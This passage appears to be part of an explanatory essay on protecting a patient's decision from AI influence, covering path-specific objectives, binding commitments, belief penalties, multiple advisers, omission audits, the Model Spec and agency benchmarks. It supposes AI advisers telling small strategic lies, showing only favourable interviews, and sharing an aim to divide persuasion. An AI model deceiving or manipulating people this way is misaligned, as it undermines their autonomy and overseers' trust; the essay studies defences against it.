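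Even with a perfect forecast, the AI could have a large influence, because its objective doesn't penalize effects on preferences. Suppose one set of interviews answers 95% of Ana's questions and happens to raise her chance of accepting the treatment by 20 percentage points, while another answers 94% and leaves her chance unchanged. A path-specific AI rewarded for answering questions would choose the first set. A penalty for changing her mind would reverse that choice, but it would also discourage the AI from telling her that the treatment had killed several patients, which ought to change her mind.

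Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommendation systems that chose articles for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific training, which does not reward a system for changing users' preferences, slowed that change with no meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same topics.

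The method is therefore safe only for stable things, meaning those an AI is unlikely to harm unless it is trying to. Farquhar and colleagues compare them to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable. The eight-week experiment supports this, since the chatbot's covert arguments hardly changed anyone's views. Ana's view of the treatment is probably less stable, since she is undecided and discusses it with the AI at length.

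### Binding commitments

Ana's conclusion may also depend on how she expects the AI to react. If she fears that the AI will stop helping her once she refuses the treatment, she has a reason to accept it regardless of its merits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts that an AI built to increase people's power would remove such fears by making binding commitments.

Suppose that even if a woman wanted to grow old, she would refuse the treatment only if she were at least 70% sure of keeping her home care, and she thinks the chance is 50%. She would accept the treatment whether or not she wanted to grow old, so she can attain only one of the two goals and has 0 bits of goal-attainment power. If the AI commits to paying for her home care whatever she decides, she can attain either goal and has 1 bit.

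Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for an AI that fully maximizes their measure and a single, perfectly rational person. The AI never loses by committing at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway, and it usually gains, because the person can plan with more confidence. The proof assumes that the AI can bind itself. In practice, someone else might have to enforce the commitment, for example by putting the money for Ana's home care in a trust.

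A commitment makes the AI predictable, but the plan it commits to may still be bad. The AI commits to whatever scores best on its measure, and with some settings that would mean taking away Ana's freedom to refuse. A promise about what happens after her decision also doesn't limit what the AI shows her beforehand.

### Penalties for false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham's penalty for false beliefs, so far only a suggestion in their paper's conclusion, would apply at that earlier stage. How well it works depends on the size of the lie. One standard measure of the gap between the AI's model and what a person believes is relative entropy,

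*D* = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the AI's probability for each outcome and *q* is the person's. In the example of Ana and Ben, the AI put each one's chance of joining the study at 50% but told the other it was 90%, so *D* is about 0.74 bits. The lie gives each person 0.32 bits of power, so if the AI subtracts λ × *D* for each of them, any λ above about 0.44 makes the lie not worth telling.

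But Ana and Ben would each join if they thought the other had a 60% chance of joining. Telling them this lie produces the same gain with a gap of only 0.03 bits, so λ would have to be about 11 to prevent it. The penalty is weakest against small lies that are just big enough to change a decision.

A broader version of the penalty could discourage an AI from misleading people with true information, which a ban on lying can't do. Suppose the AI introduces Ana only to contented patients, and she concludes that 95% of patients are glad they had the treatment, when the figure in the AI's model is 70%. Nobody has lied to her, but her estimate is still well above the AI's. To cover this case, designers would have to extend the penalty from beliefs about what other people will do to beliefs about the treatment, and the AI would need to know what Ana believes. The penalty still wouldn't help with the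 question of whether a calmer temperament is worth having, because there is no correct probability to compare her answer with.

### Several advisers

Ana could also consult several AI advisers. Carey and Everitt mention debates between advisers as one way to keep people vigilant, since each adviser has a reason to point out what the others omit.

The benefit depends on how similar the advisers are. Suppose each adviser's choice of material would shift Ana's chance of accepting by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the combined effect on her is the average of these shifts. If any two advisers' shifts have correlation ρ, the average for *n* advisers has a standard deviation of 5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). The table gives this standard deviation in percentage points.

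| Correlation between advisers | 1 adviser | 5 advisers | 20 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If one company runs all twenty advisers on the same model, the correlation could be close to 1, and Ana would get almost no protection from the other nineteen. She might even be worse off, because agreement among twenty advisers looks like strong evidence. Telling some copies to argue the opposite case would help her hear both sides, but it wouldn't reveal a consideration the shared model tends to overlook.

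Advisers from different companies should do better, though their slants may still overlap, as they did among the models Giannouris and colleagues tested. The calculation also assumes the slants are accidental. If the advisers shared an aim, they could divide the work of persuading Ana. Her sister and her doctor have slants too, but theirs are less likely to match an AI's.

### Sources Ana picks and a record of omissions

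If Ana chooses her own sources, the AI does less of the selecting. This works best if she can find them without its help, for example through a patients' association or a public archive. If she asks the AI for a list to choose from, the AI has already done much of the selecting. Even if she becomes less dependent on the AI, she may pick people who agree with her and hear a narrower range of views.

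The AI could also keep a record of what it considered showing Ana but left out. She would never have time to read it all, but an auditor could check samples. Suppose 70% of the 10,000 recorded interviews with treated patients are favourable, but 19 of the 20 that the AI showed Ana are. A random selection of 20 would include at least 19 favourable interviews less than 1% of the time, so the auditor should ask for an explanation. It may be innocent, such as a request from Ana to hear from patients her own age.

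An AI that wrote its own record could leave things out of it too, so a separate system should keep the record. Even a complete record would cover only material the AI had considered. It wouldn't show that Ana might have been able to choose a reversible dose if the AI had funded different research ten years earlier.

### The rules developers write

Developers already tell their models not to steer people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that OpenAI will not allow the models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own decisions. This help can include questioning users' assumptions and giving critical feedback.

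According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version of the Model Spec also prohibited steering users through selective emphasis or omission. For example, an answer about climate policy should include both economic and environmental arguments. Businesses that build products on the models could change their style or specialize them, but could not present a model as neutral while secretly using it to promote an agenda. This would rule out a commercial version of the chatbot that covertly argued for or against basic income.

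OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't train its models to pursue their own view of the good of humanity. The models are meant to follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If they obeyed only the instructions that fit OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Similar reasoning supports process-based help. But OpenAI still has to decide which perspectives are so important that leaving them out counts as steering. That decision is fairly easy for a short answer about climate policy but much harder for years of conversation with Ana.

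### Measuring support for human agency

A written rule is useful only if models follow it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models with 3,000 simulated requests. The tests cover six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding value manipulation
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
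- maintaining social boundaries

Each answer starts with 10 points, and another language model deducts points for specific faults. In one test, a statistics student wanted help thinking through a problem without being given the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, and it scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0, because its deductions came to 18 points.

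Two of the behaviours are especially relevant to Ana. In the test of whether models leave important decisions to the user, simulated users asked the model to decide something like whether to quit a job, and said they would act on its answer. Models consistently declined at first, so the researchers added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The test of value manipulation gives the user an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money. The model loses points if it steers the user towards the benefit. Ana faces a much more serious conflict of the same kind, because she wants to keep her temperament but could live for centuries if she gave it up.

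Sturgeon and colleagues found that AI models gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so the overall ranking could mislead someone in Ana's position. More capable models weren't consistently better. The models tested are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's systems. The researchers also collected ratings from 468 people for some of the answers. They discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard. Some users prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and people disagree about what agency is.

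*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much broader benchmark. It ran 48,540 conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults, using 809 measures from 26 benchmarks, with six conversations per measure for each model. The models showed beneficial behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations of it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations of harm. A language model scored the conversations, and the majority view of expert reviewers matched its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The measures cover physical safety, privacy and legal rights as well as agency, so the totals don't show how often models influence people's conclusions.

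Developers could also use such scores to choose what a model says. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates several replies to someone who wants support. It then picks one using a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalizes dependence and coercion. On a benchmark of problems such as overprotection and manipulative care, it scored 0.25 higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 0.07 higher than training on preferences. The system chose its replies using the kind of score that measured its success, so some gain was expected, but a small human evaluation also found an improvement.

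These benchmarks mostly test how a model treats a simulated user in a short conversation, so a model could get full marks for leaving the decision to Ana even if it had spent a year introducing her only to satisfied patients.

### Reducing influence or exposing it

Sources that Ana finds for herself reduce the AI's influence most directly, because the AI then controls less of what she hears. Independent advisers reduce any one system's influence if they don't share its slant. Three other methods address narrower problems. Path-specific objectives could remove an AI's reason to change what Ana wants, binding commitments could remove her fear of how it will react, and belief penalties could remove some of the false impressions it gives her. Even with all three, accurate answers to her own questions could still sway her.

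Non-obstruction and a working off switch mainly protect what Ana can do after the AI has influenced her. Records and benchmarks let someone notice the influence and object to it, but don't reduce it directly. Written rules reduce it only as far as models follow them, though they also give people a standard to hold the developer to.

If an auditor discovers the one-sided interviews a month after Ana starts the treatment, that may help the next patient but comes too late for her. An objection helps her only while she can still act on it, so finding such problems is more useful during the years when she is still thinking. Before she does anything irreversible, someone the AI didn't choose should review what it left out and tell her what they find.
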